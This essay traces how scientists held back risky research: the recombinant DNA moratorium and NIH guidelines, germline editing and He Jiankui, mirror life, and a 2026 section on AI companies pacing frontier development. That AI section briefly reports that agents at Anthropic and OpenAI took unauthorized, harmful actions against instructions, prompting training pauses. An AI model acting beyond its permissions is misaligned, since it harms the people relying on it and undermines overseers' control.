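Researchers could also wait without falling behind their competitors. Fredrickson describes priority in discovery as the scientist's "paramount personal reward", and a halt that includes every serious competitor leaves their relative positions roughly unchanged. Anyone wondering whether the leading laboratories would use the pause to get ahead could see that Berg, Boyer, Cohen and Watson were among the letter's signatories.

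A defector would have found it hard to work unnoticed, because researchers depended on one another for materials. People kept calling Berg to request what they needed to use the technique. He could ask what they had in mind, and some described what he called "some kind of horror experiment". Andrew Lewis, the NIH virologist, had tried something similar in 1971 with hybrid viruses he was reluctant to share unless recipients acknowledged the possible hazards. Watson listed ways to force Lewis to hand them over. Lewis sent samples the following month, but he kept pressing the NIH to require a signed memorandum from recipients, which it eventually did.

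All this suggests that proceeding alone in 1974 had a payoff of roughly 3. The temptation to proceed grew once the technique became easy and valuable. Distillations reports that a student in Berg's own laboratory had gone behind his back to work with Boyer and Cohen on the frog experiment. This was in 1973, before the moratorium, but it shows how little even a worried laboratory head could control.

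### Two breaches of the later rules

By 1977 the NIH had guidelines, and the researchers it funded could use only plasmids that it had certified. Several groups were racing to isolate the gene for insulin, which diabetics then had to get from animals. Boyer had co-founded a company, Genentech, the year before, so coming first now had commercial as well as scientific value.

Early that year a team in the laboratories of William Rutter and Howard Goodman at UCSF used a plasmid called pBR322 to clone the rat insulin gene. The NIH's advisory committee had approved pBR322 in January, but the NIH did not certify it until July. When the team realised that the plasmid was not yet certified, they destroyed the clones and repeated the work with one that was. They published in *Science* in June without mentioning the first attempt. The journalist Nicholas Wade revealed that attempt in the same journal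 in September, and senators questioned Rutter and Boyer at a hearing in November.

The breach made almost no difference to safety, since the NIH soon certified the same plasmid. It is more interesting as a test of compliance, because the team gave up a result they badly wanted, though only after using the plasmid. They lost several weeks and faced some public embarrassment, but they kept their NIH funding and still published before their rivals. A laboratory in a similar race might reasonably have concluded that the expected penalty was small.

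The consequences were much worse for Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles. He wanted to treat beta-thalassaemia, a severe inherited anaemia, by putting working genes into patients' bone marrow cells. In July 1980, while his university's committee on human experiments was still considering the proposal, he treated one patient in Jerusalem and another in Naples. The committee turned him down a few days later. He had told the Israeli authorities that he would not use recombinant DNA, but then used it because he thought it would work better. The treatment seems to have neither helped nor harmed the patients.

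The *Los Angeles Times* broke the story that October. Cline resigned as head of his division, and in 1981 an NIH inquiry found that he had broken the rules on human subjects and recombinant DNA. He lost some of his federal grants. For three years, anyone at the NIH who reviewed an application from him would also receive the inquiry's findings.

Journalists exposed both breaches, so detection depended on luck. But Cline's career relied on public money, so the NIH could punish him wherever he had done the experiment. After that, American researchers tempted to operate abroad had a good idea of how they would be punished. Nobody attempted another such treatment until NIH researchers began an approved trial in 1990, although the failure of Cline's method may have discouraged people as much as his punishment did.

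### Editing the human germline

The next important attempt to hold researchers back concerned germline editing, which makes inheritable changes to the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm. CRISPR made this look practical soon after 2012. In January 2015 Jennifer Doudna, one of its developers, invited about 18 people, including Berg and Baltimore, to a meeting in Napa, California. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns for tighter public control of such technologies, Doudna modeled the meeting on the 1975 Asilomar conference, and critics said she needed to hear from people outside the laboratory. In March the participants published a recommendation in *Science* that strongly discouraged any attempt at clinical germline editing while discussion continued.

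A month later a team in Guangzhou reported that it had edited human embryos. The team used embryos that could not develop into babies, so it did nothing the Napa group had advised against, but the paper showed how soon someone might start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

In December 2015 the US National Academies, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Britain's Royal Society jointly organised a much larger meeting in Washington, as *Points to consider in the development of national human genome editing policy* records. The Chinese co-sponsor was important because American scientists could not reassure one another about laboratories in Shenzhen. The organising committee, chaired by Baltimore, issued a statement at the end of the meeting.

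The committee said it would be "irresponsible to proceed with any clinical use of germline editing" until the questions of safety and efficacy were resolved, weighing risks, benefits and alternatives, and until there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate.

Under the committee's statement, anyone who started a pregnancy with an edited embryo in 2016 would clearly have broken the norm. But the committee did not say who would judge whether its conditions had been met, or how to tell when a society had reached consensus. In 1974 researchers knew which meeting would review the halt and when. Scientists in 2015 had no such date, so an ambitious one could decide for himself that the conditions had been met.

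In February 2017 a committee of 22 experts convened by the US National Academies examined more closely when heritable editing might become acceptable. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* summarises its conclusion, which surprised some readers: such editing was impermissible for now but might eventually be justified for certain medical purposes, though not for enhancement. The committee set strict criteria, including that there be no reasonable alternative and that the purpose be to prevent a serious disease. But it asked for continuing public participation instead of the consensus that the 2015 statement had asked for, which removed the hardest condition to meet.

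Within weeks, He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, was recruiting couples in which the man had HIV. He planned to disable CCR5, a gene that HIV uses to enter cells, so that the children would resist infection. His application for ethical approval, dated March 2017, cited the new American report as support for editing embryos against serious disease. It also compared the project with in vitro fertilisation, whose developer had won a Nobel Prize.

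That comparison gives a fair idea of what He Jiankui thought he stood to gain. The restraint of other scientists did not make it safe for him to wait, because it left the first edited baby, and the fame he expected from it, to anyone willing to ignore them. Assurance that others would hold back would not have changed that, and he evidently did not expect a serious penalty.

He announced the birth of twin girls on 25 November 2018, just before the second international summit opened in Hong Kong. *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy* reports that specialists soon pointed out that fathers with HIV could have uninfected children using existing techniques. His experiment therefore failed the American committee's requirement that there be no reasonable alternative. According to *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs*, he had offered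 the parents treatment, care and allowances worth $40,000, did not explain the technical terms, and broke some of the ethical principles he had published himself.

The report did not authorise what he did, but it let him describe his plan, which nearly everyone would reject, as the next step on a recognised path. He had the money and the couples, so he might well have gone ahead without the report, but it would have been harder to present the plan to a hospital ethics committee as respectable.

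Several American scientists had learned privately of He Jiankui's intentions, and some tried to talk him out of them, but none raised a public alarm before the embryos were implanted. They had no obvious place to report him, and a scientist who breaks a colleague's confidence has to be fairly sure of the facts.

On 30 December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, then about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. *Human genome editing* reports that He and two embryologists, Zhang Renli and Qin Jinzhou, pleaded guilty. The embryologists received lighter sentences. The charge relied on the defendants' lack of medical licences and their breach of Chinese regulations, since ignoring a summit statement is not a crime.

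The organisers of the Hong Kong meeting condemned the experiment but also moved closer to permitting such work under better conditions. They wrote that it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials. Critics found the timing strange because the field had just learned that one of its members would go ahead too early.

In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries replied in *Nature* by calling for a moratorium on the clinical use of heritable editing. They included Eric Lander, Feng Zhang, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Berg, 45 years after his own letter. As *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* notes, they supported continued laboratory research on germline cells and treatments that patients would not pass on. They proposed a fixed period, perhaps five years, in which no country would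 allow clinical use. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave notice, explained its reasons publicly and established that its own society broadly agreed.

A fixed period would have repaired the main defect of the 2015 text, because everyone could tell when it ended. Baltimore and Doudna did not sign. Baltimore thought the word "moratorium" was too rigid, and Doudna thought one effectively existed already. Their caution had some basis, since an international halt that nobody enforced might have stopped only people who were already waiting. But the looser wording of 2015 had already failed to prevent the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018.

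He Jiankui's punishment has probably deterred researchers more than any of the statements. In an amendment that took effect in 2021, China made it a crime to implant edited human embryos, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases. In the United States, Congress has since late 2015 barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials of heritable editing. In 2020, Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies and found 75 countries that prohibited heritable editing, a few of them with exceptions, and none that expressly permitted it.

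The best evidence that the norm also has some effect of its own comes from Russia. In 2019 the geneticist Denis Rebrikov said publicly that he wanted to edit embryos from deaf couples so that the couples could have hearing children. The health ministry called this premature and cited the World Health Organization's position. Rebrikov is not known to have gone ahead.

The organisers of the third summit, in London in 2023, declared that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time". In May 2025 three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium. But by the end of that year at least two American start-ups were raising money for embryo-editing research. They said they would work openly and prove safety first. Investors had little to do with He, and their arrival raises the payoff from being first, which summit statements do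 not address.

### Mirror life

Researchers concerned about mirror life are trying to stop work on creating it before anyone is able to do so. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA with right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Enzymes, antibodies and the viruses that attack bacteria recognise molecules by shape, so many would fail to bind to it. It might therefore infect people, animals and plants, and spread with few natural enemies.

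In December 2024, 38 scientists described this danger in *Science*, with an accompanying technical report of about 300 pages. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence showed that the organisms would be safe, and that funders make clear they would not support attempts to create them. They estimated that the ability to make mirror bacteria was at least ten years away. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up that work.

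She dropped a line of work and said why, and that kind of evidence is hard to find for most meetings. But she made her decision before the public meetings on mirror life began, so although they helped spread the norm, they don't explain her restraint. Participants discussed mirror life at the Asilomar anniversary in February 2025, the Institut Pasteur in Paris hosted a conference on it that June, and the University of Manchester held another in September.

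A laboratory would currently gain very little by trying to build a complete mirror cell alone. No laboratory could finish one quickly, the work would be expensive, and the result might kill the people who made it. A handful of funders could make the work almost impossible by refusing grants. It is therefore a good time to agree not to build one, while nobody has a finished experiment to give up or investors to disappoint.

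Mirror-image proteins and nucleic acids, the parts of a mirror cell, might make durable medicines because the body's enzymes break them down slowly. At the meetings in 2025, people disagreed about how far towards a cell such work should go. Much of the argument concerned a mirror ribosome, a molecular machine that could produce mirror proteins cheaply but would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. Ting Zhu, a chemist at Westlake University in China whose group had already made an enzyme able to copy the RNA of such a ribosome, argued against stopping research on the molecules. A funder that rules out only mirror cells does not settle how far the work should go, and each step may look harmless to the researchers taking it.

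### Pacing AI in 2026

Holding back is much harder for AI companies than for the mirror-life researchers, because the companies already have products and investors. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, published a report on how the industry might pause. According to a summary from Fudan University, Anthropic argued that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind technically and commercially without making the world safer (the 0 in the table). Anthropic concluded that leading laboratories in several countries would have to pause together, under conditions that others could verify.

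The next month employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the letter asking the US government to support an international effort on ways to slow automated AI development. The list of signatories has since grown to 1,386 and includes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need ways to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

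Schulman's reason makes sense in an assurance game. If every company privately wants to slow down but thinks its rivals don't, a public list of names can correct the mistake. But the signatories did not promise to wait. Like Singer and Söll in 1973, they asked somebody else to look into the matter.

Two pauses followed within weeks. In August, OpenAI said it was pausing some model work after finding that its upcoming model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic, which had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were good enough to continue. On 1 September, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some work. It had suspended certain cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, some of the riskier training of unreleased models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training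 after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited the letter. A simpler explanation is that both companies had just seen their own AI agents take harmful actions against instructions. The episode also shows how badly rivals can misread each other. In August an outsider would have thought OpenAI was waiting while Anthropic proceeded, but Anthropic had also stopped part of its work. In an assurance game, a pause cannot lead others to join if they don't know about it.

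By mid-September Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all said that AI development should slow. Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), and a White House accord later encouraged similar steps. Such evaluators could help AI companies detect a breach early, as shared materials did for biologists in 1974, but they would not make a breach less profitable.

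On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company wanted to improve security and alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour fits human intentions. No particular incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" in an industry where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on making models more capable. Amodei suggested a law requiring everyone to wait 60 to 90 days.

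Forecasters quickly estimated how much time these measures would buy:

| Measure | Modelled effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later; nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence 37 days later | Gould and Bostock |
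| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence 126 days later | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research about 2 months later; nearly all white-collar work 3.5–5 months later | Lifland |

The figures come from Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and from Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They are not independent, since both sources used models built by Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project. Lifland gives medians of very wide distributions and thinks the estimate of 2–3 days is slightly too low. That delay is so much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic's other research continues. The waiting periods have more effect because they apply to every new model, though researchers can keep using the previous one, which is only slightly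 worse.

If these estimates are roughly right, Anthropic gave up little capability, so its rivals learned little about what it would do when waiting meant giving up more. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared the industry to a car in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, which ought to stop, not just slow down. But a company that has never held back gives its rivals even less reason to trust it, and a small first step can lead to larger ones if others match it.

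Waiting may also hurt companies less than they suppose. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence, especially for a company listed less than two weeks earlier, but investors did not treat the delay as a disaster. Responsible practices may also attract recruits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. If so, waiting alone scores more than 0 in the assurance game. If that score rises from 0 to 1, a laboratory will wait once it thinks its rival has a one-in-two chance of waiting, rather than the two-in-three chance it needed before.

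OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman called for evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and for companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each successive threshold. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported the proposal as a call for AI laboratories to agree on those limits. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

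A shared measure would let companies see whether a rival had exceeded a limit, and the lack of one has made every earlier promise hard to check. But the limits can be changed, and a company close to one would have a strong reason to argue for changing it. Altman and Brockman's two principles also include no penalty, so they would work only if each company prefers a joint slowdown to a lead of its own. Companies competing for stock market listings and government contracts may not. Agreeing to slow down could also expose them to penalties under competition law, which is why the AP's September report mentions an antitrust exemption. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before acting on safety.

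Perhaps ten companies are near the front, few enough for agreement to be possible in principle, but several are Chinese. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore require a deal with China. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. He wants the US government to block training or releases that present an unacceptable risk. That would subject American companies to a penalty they cannot impose on one another, but it would not bind companies in China.

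## How a statement becomes an enforced rule

The participants who voted at Asilomar in 1975 could not inspect a laboratory or take away anyone's grant. Their statement could bind researchers who disliked it only if a body with power over money, publication or law adopted it. The NIH had that power because it funded much of the research. Over the next sixteen months, it turned the thirteen-page statement into detailed federal guidelines.

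### A scale of risks and a scale of precautions

In their summary statement, Berg and colleagues asked researchers to build containment into the design of every experiment and to match it to the estimated risk. They admitted the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first", so they described four levels of containment and provisionally assigned types of experiment to them, expecting the assignments to change as people learned more.

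| Level | Type of experiment | Main precautions, added to those of lower levels |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Hazards are well understood and small | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low risk | Creates new kinds of organism, but probably no more harmful or harder to treat | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate risk | Might well create something that causes disease or ecological damage | Gloves, air pressure below that of surrounding rooms, weakened bacteria and vectors |
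| High risk | Could cause severe disease or damage | Airlocks, showers, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria and vectors |

Berg and colleagues asked researchers to defer three kinds of experiment, even if they had the best facilities: cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of a potentially harmful culture. The participants also agreed to give safer bacteria and vectors to anyone who wanted them. This made researchers more likely to comply, because they could not follow a rule about weakened bacteria without a supply of them.

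### One experiment under two sets of rules

To find a particular mouse gene by a shotgun experiment, a biologist cuts up all of a mouse's DNA, joins the random pieces to plasmids, and puts them into *E. coli*. She then searches thousands of bacterial colonies for the one that carries her gene, without knowing what the others carry. Berg and colleagues were especially wary of DNA from warm-blooded animals because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could harm people.

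Under the 1975 statement, she needs a moderate-risk laboratory, and bacteria and vectors shown to grow poorly outside it. Researchers were still developing such bacteria and vectors in February 1975, so she would probably have to wait. Once she has isolated the gene and fully characterised it, she may use either ordinary vectors in the same laboratory or safer vectors in a low-risk one.

The NIH guidelines of 1976 put physical and biological precautions on separate scales. Maxine Singer explained both to fellow scientists in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977). The physical levels ran from P1, standard good practice in a microbiology laboratory, to P4, an isolated facility built for maximum containment. P2 and P3 added safety cabinets and increasingly strict control of access and air.

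The levels of biological containment for *E. coli* ran from EK1 to EK3. EK1 used K-12, the standard laboratory strain, with vectors that seldom pass to other bacteria. For EK2, the developer had to weaken the bacteria or vectors and show in laboratory tests that the vector's genes would survive outside special conditions in no more than one in 100 million cells. EK3 also required confirming this in animals, including humans or other primates.

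A millilitre of dense culture can hold a billion bacteria, so even under the EK2 limit, spilling one millilitre could leave about 10⁹ × 10⁻⁸ = 10 bacteria able to perpetuate the foreign DNA, and spilling ten litres could leave 100,000. This helps explain why the guidelines paired every biological level with a physical one and also limited the volume of hazardous cultures.

For the mouse experiment, the biologist needs P3 and EK2. If she first purifies the gene until it makes up at least 99% of her sample, and has evidence that it is harmless, she may go down one step on either scale.

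| DNA put into *E. coli* | 1975 statement | 1976 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Random pieces from a monkey | Moderate risk, weakened bacteria and vectors | P3 with EK3, or P4 with EK2 |
| Random pieces from a mouse | Moderate risk, weakened bacteria and vectors | P3 with EK2 |
| Purified, harmless mouse gene | Low risk, ordinary vectors | P2 with EK2, or P3 with EK1 |
| Random pieces from an adult frog | Low risk, safest bacteria and vectors available | P2 with EK2 |
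| Random pieces from a frog embryo | Low risk, safest bacteria and vectors available | P2 with EK1 |

By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval. Anyone who wanted to clone random monkey DNA therefore needed one of the few P4 laboratories, although the guidelines appeared to offer a choice.

Both texts treat the mouse experiment about the same way, but the later one is much easier to enforce. In 1975 a biologist could decide for herself whether her bacteria grew poorly enough, while in 1976 they had to meet a numerical standard and the NIH director had to certify them. Roy Curtiss bred the first strain to pass, χ1776.

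### From interim rules to federal guidelines

The NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), established in October 1974, adopted the Asilomar text as interim rules at its first meeting, on 28 February 1975. Its members then had to write more specific rules.

NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) describes the drafting that followed. A subcommittee under David Hogness, a Stanford biochemist, wrote the first version, and the full committee revised it that July at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. Many people wrote in to criticise the revision, most because they found it too lax. A second subcommittee, under Elizabeth Kutter, produced another version. In December the full committee met in La Jolla, California, with all three versions laid out for line-by-line comparison, and voted on them item by item.

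This was the kind of procedure Stanley Cohen had wanted at Asilomar, but the RAC took ten months to produce a text. The procedure also gave some of the earlier dissenters a say. By mid-1976 the RAC's members included Curtiss, who had wanted tighter restrictions, and Waclaw Szybalski, one of the five known opponents in the 1975 vote.

The final decision belonged to the NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, who later wrote a history of the conference. In February 1976 he held a public meeting with advisers on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment, and heard outside witnesses. He sent some of their objections back to the RAC, then issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. Under American law, an agency was expected to study the environmental effects of such a decision first. Fredrickson ordered a study but did not wait for it, because he thought hazardous organisms were more likely to escape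 without guidelines.

In a press release, the NIH (1976) put the guidelines into force the same day and noted that the Asilomar recommendations would have allowed research under less strict conditions. The list of forbidden experiments had grown to include releasing organisms with recombinant DNA into the environment, making plant diseases more dangerous, and giving microbes resistance to important drugs that they would not acquire naturally. But the RAC could now make exceptions to the ten-litre limit for work of direct benefit to society.

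### Grants as leverage

The NIH designed its safety checks to take place before it awarded a grant. Applicants had to estimate the hazard and state the containment they would use. Their institution had to set up a biohazards committee, which certified that the laboratory met the requirements. The NIH's scientific reviewers then made their own assessment. Under the procedures NIH staff proposed, reviewers could recommend rejecting an application if its precautions were irresponsibly weak. A new Office of Recombinant DNA Activities would check the paperwork before any award.

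The staff also planned to write to researchers who already had grants. These researchers would have to stop any work that did not comply, though they could ask to keep bacteria they had made under the Asilomar recommendations. The NIH planned to ask journal editors to request a description of containment in every relevant article, so that readers could notice a breach.

LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the RAC, wrote in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that researchers were likely to follow the guidelines because they knew a breach could endanger their funding. The cases of the UCSF insulin team and Martin Cline only partly support this, since journalists discovered both breaches. A local committee could certify a safety cabinet without knowing what researchers did in the laboratory afterwards.

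At first the guidelines covered only work that the NIH conducted or paid for. Several other federal agencies, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense, soon applied them to their own grantees. Companies spending their own money could still ignore them. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, reported that most industries had decided to comply, and Congress never passed a law requiring them to.

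Companies had reasons to cooperate. A company that ignored the NIH guidelines and injured someone would have looked negligent in court, and an accident might have led to legislation. From 1980, the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee reviewed proposals for large-scale production that companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly submitted voluntarily, and it was sometimes asked to discuss trade secrets in private. But companies could choose what to submit, and the NIH had no grants to withdraw from them if they broke the guidelines.

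### How Britain covered companies

The British government could regulate laboratories without a new law because Parliament had passed the Health and Safety at Work Act in 1974. In August 1975, the education secretary, Fred Mulley, asked a working party under Sir Robert Williams to draft a code of practice. He accepted the general principles of its report a year later (Hansard, 1976). A central group would advise on each experiment. Laboratories would cooperate voluntarily at first, and regulations would later require them to notify the group of their plans.

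This body, the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG), had a much broader membership than the first RAC. *The International Politics and Operational Control of Potentially Dangerous Technology* (Russell, 1984) lists a chairman, eight scientific and medical experts, four trade unionists, four representatives of the public interest and two of management. The scientists had enough votes to be influential but not enough to decide everything themselves.

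British biologists described their proposed experiments to GMAG instead of looking them up in guidelines, as American biologists could. GMAG's members considered the laboratory and the staff's experience as well as the DNA, then recommended one of four categories of physical containment, but banned nothing outright. By mid-February 1978 they had received 102 proposals from 27 centres, including some industrial laboratories. Central screening suited a small country, but the NIH considered it inappropriate for the United States, where many more laboratories would have needed it.

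The notification rules took effect on 1 August 1978, as Hansard (1978) records, and applied to companies as well as universities. Officials had needed more than one attempt to write them. An early draft covered any activity likely to alter the genetic constitution of any organism, which critics said would include making yoghurt and having children.

The final rules required notification but did not oblige anyone to follow GMAG's advice. The pressure to follow it came from the Health and Safety Executive, the government's workplace inspectorate, which inspected laboratories before any work in the two highest categories began and could visit other laboratories unannounced. Companies worried that GMAG's members might leak their secrets, so members with a conflicting interest withdrew from sensitive cases and the rest signed a confidentiality declaration. A parliamentary committee disliked having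 "first and second class members", but the compromise kept companies participating.

A disaster in another field showed the danger of leaving inspection to close colleagues. An advisory group made up only of experts oversaw British work on known pathogens, and in 1976 it sent an inspector to Henry Bedson's smallpox laboratory at Birmingham University. The laboratory had no airlock or shower, but the inspector overlooked this because he trusted Bedson's reputation. In 1978 a photographer at the university, Janet Parker, caught smallpox and died. Bedson killed himself. The government later added trade union representation to the group, making it more like GMAG.

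Russell found that about thirty countries had adopted guidelines by 1979, many of which combined American and British rules. The guidelines still differed between countries, and some researchers could avoid strict rules by travelling. When the Dutch government urged "the greatest possible restraint", Dutch scientists did nearly all their recombinant DNA work in foreign laboratories or with DNA that others had isolated and purified elsewhere.

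### New evidence about the risk

In June 1977 about fifty scientists, many of them specialists in infectious disease, met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether *E. coli* K-12 could become dangerous. The bacterium had lived in laboratories for half a century. When volunteers swallowed it, it usually disappeared from their guts within days. To cause an epidemic, a bacterium also needs several abilities at once, such as surviving in the gut, attaching to its wall and spreading to other people. Researchers had deliberately put genes from a dysentery bacterium into K-12 and failed to make it cause disease, so a random piece of mouse DNA seemed very unlikely to make it dangerous.

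The chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, wrote to Fredrickson that the participants agreed unanimously that inserting DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. The historian Susan Wright later argued that people drew too broad a conclusion from this. Participants had been less certain whether foreign genes could pass from K-12 to hardier gut bacteria, and whether a strain that could not spread might still make a laboratory worker ill.

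Another discovery that year was that stretches of non-coding DNA interrupt most animal genes. Animal cells remove the matching parts of a gene's RNA copy before making a protein, but bacteria cannot, so a bacterium carrying a random mouse gene would seldom make a working mouse protein. This was reassuring about animal DNA, but it did not apply to genes that researchers had altered so that bacteria could use them, and companies wanted to alter genes in this way.

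The NIH had also argued in its 1976 statement that foreign DNA would usually be a burden to a bacterium, and gave a calculation. Suppose the altered bacteria make up 90% of a population but grow 10% more slowly than their natural relatives. They start with a ratio of 9 to 1. If the natural bacteria divide every hour, the ratio after *t* hours is:

9 × 2^(−0.1*t*)

It falls to about one in a million after 231 hours, or just under ten days, compared with the NIH figure of about eight days. But the calculation assumes that the foreign gene is a disadvantage. The NIH acknowledged that a gene for antibiotic resistance might help the bacteria in a hospital.

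The most direct test used polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily. In a P4 laboratory, Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe of the NIH put its DNA into weakened *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or injection. They and their colleagues reported in 1979 that live bacteria carrying a plasmid with the viral DNA did not infect the mice. Some purified forms of the recombinant DNA did cause infection when injected, though far less readily than the virus itself. Most scientists found these results reassuring, but critics replied that the experiment had still shown a new route of infection.

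### How the rules loosened

The 1976 guidelines provided for an annual review but included no procedure for proposing changes. Walters thinks this omission caused more trouble than their initial strictness, because people could see any proposed change as an attack on a fixed code.

Fredrickson dates the first substantive relaxation of the guidelines to the end of 1978. Under that December's revision, the NIH also had to publish a proposed change at least 30 days before the RAC discussed it in public, and the director then made the decision. A week after the revision, the NIH added 14 members to the committee, six of whom were not biologists.

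In January 1980 the NIH lowered the physical containment required for many experiments with K-12, the host in about 80% of all studies, and let many researchers notify only their local committee. It relaxed the requirements again that November, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 research from the guidelines altogether. The biologist with the mouse gene, who had needed P3 containment and a specially weakened strain five years earlier, could now use the ordinary strain without following the guidelines.

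In April 1981 David Baltimore and Allan Campbell went further and proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code without penalties. A working group of the RAC disagreed. Its chair, Susan Gottesman, offered an alternative that simplified the rules but kept them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding. In February 1982 the RAC supported Gottesman's alternative by 17 votes to 3, according to Johnson, and the NIH adopted it in April.

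British officials kept the legal basis of their system when they abolished the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group in 1984 and gave its work to a committee under the workplace safety authorities. In Hansard's *Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group*, a minister explained that experts now considered the hazards, "though real", smaller than people had feared. The new committee and the Health and Safety Executive later proposed widening the definition of genetic manipulation and requiring individual notification of certain high-risk experiments, according to The Scientist's *U. K. Revises Rules on Gene Engineering*.

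### What remains

As laboratory hazards took less of its time, the RAC turned to experiments that put genes into patients. It issued guidance on these in 1985 and reviewed proposals in public, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed them in private. By 1996 the NIH director, Harold Varmus, thought the two reviews overlapped too much, and that July the NIH proposed abolishing the committee (NIH, *Recombinant DNA Research*, 1996). After objections from groups including the American Society for Microbiology, the NIH kept a smaller RAC but took away its power to approve experiments. In 2019 the NIH ended the RAC's review of individual gene therapy trials, renamed the committee and broadened its remit to cover emerging biotechnologies.

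The guidelines are still in force, though the RAC no longer exists. They cover all recombinant DNA work at any institution that receives NIH support for such research, including privately funded projects. Local biosafety committees, which succeeded the biohazards committees of 1976, still review the work, and the four physical containment levels are now called BL1 to BL4. Most experiments with E. coli K-12 remain exempt.

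Some of the oldest restrictions have lasted best. Researchers still need special approval to clone genes for extremely potent toxins, or to give a microbe drug resistance that it would not acquire naturally and that could make a disease harder to treat. Berg and his co-signers had asked scientists to halt experiments of these kinds in July 1974. Cultures larger than ten litres still require extra precautions, though they are now routine with approval. In 2024 the NIH added provisions on gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population.

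### Why the rules loosened

One explanation is that the norm worked as its drafters intended. They had asked for strict rules at first and looser ones if the evidence was good. The NIH changed the rules in stages through a public procedure, and the RAC kept them mandatory even when a founder of the system proposed making them voluntary. The restrictions stayed for potent toxins and drug resistance, where the danger did not depend on speculation about K-12. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) describes the result as four decades of successful self-regulation. That term fits the drafting of the rules better than their enforcement, since a federal agency made them a condition of its grants and its director made the final decisions.

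The fear was also largely mistaken, at least about ordinary experiments with K-12. The evidence from Falmouth and the polyoma tests supported this conclusion, and by about 1978 more than 250 investigations had found no sign of harm. Ephraim Anderson and William Smith had already presented data at Asilomar suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. But their work did not settle what tumour-virus DNA might do, and Walters reasonably argues that nobody in 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the harm. He estimates that caution caused at most two or three years of delay.

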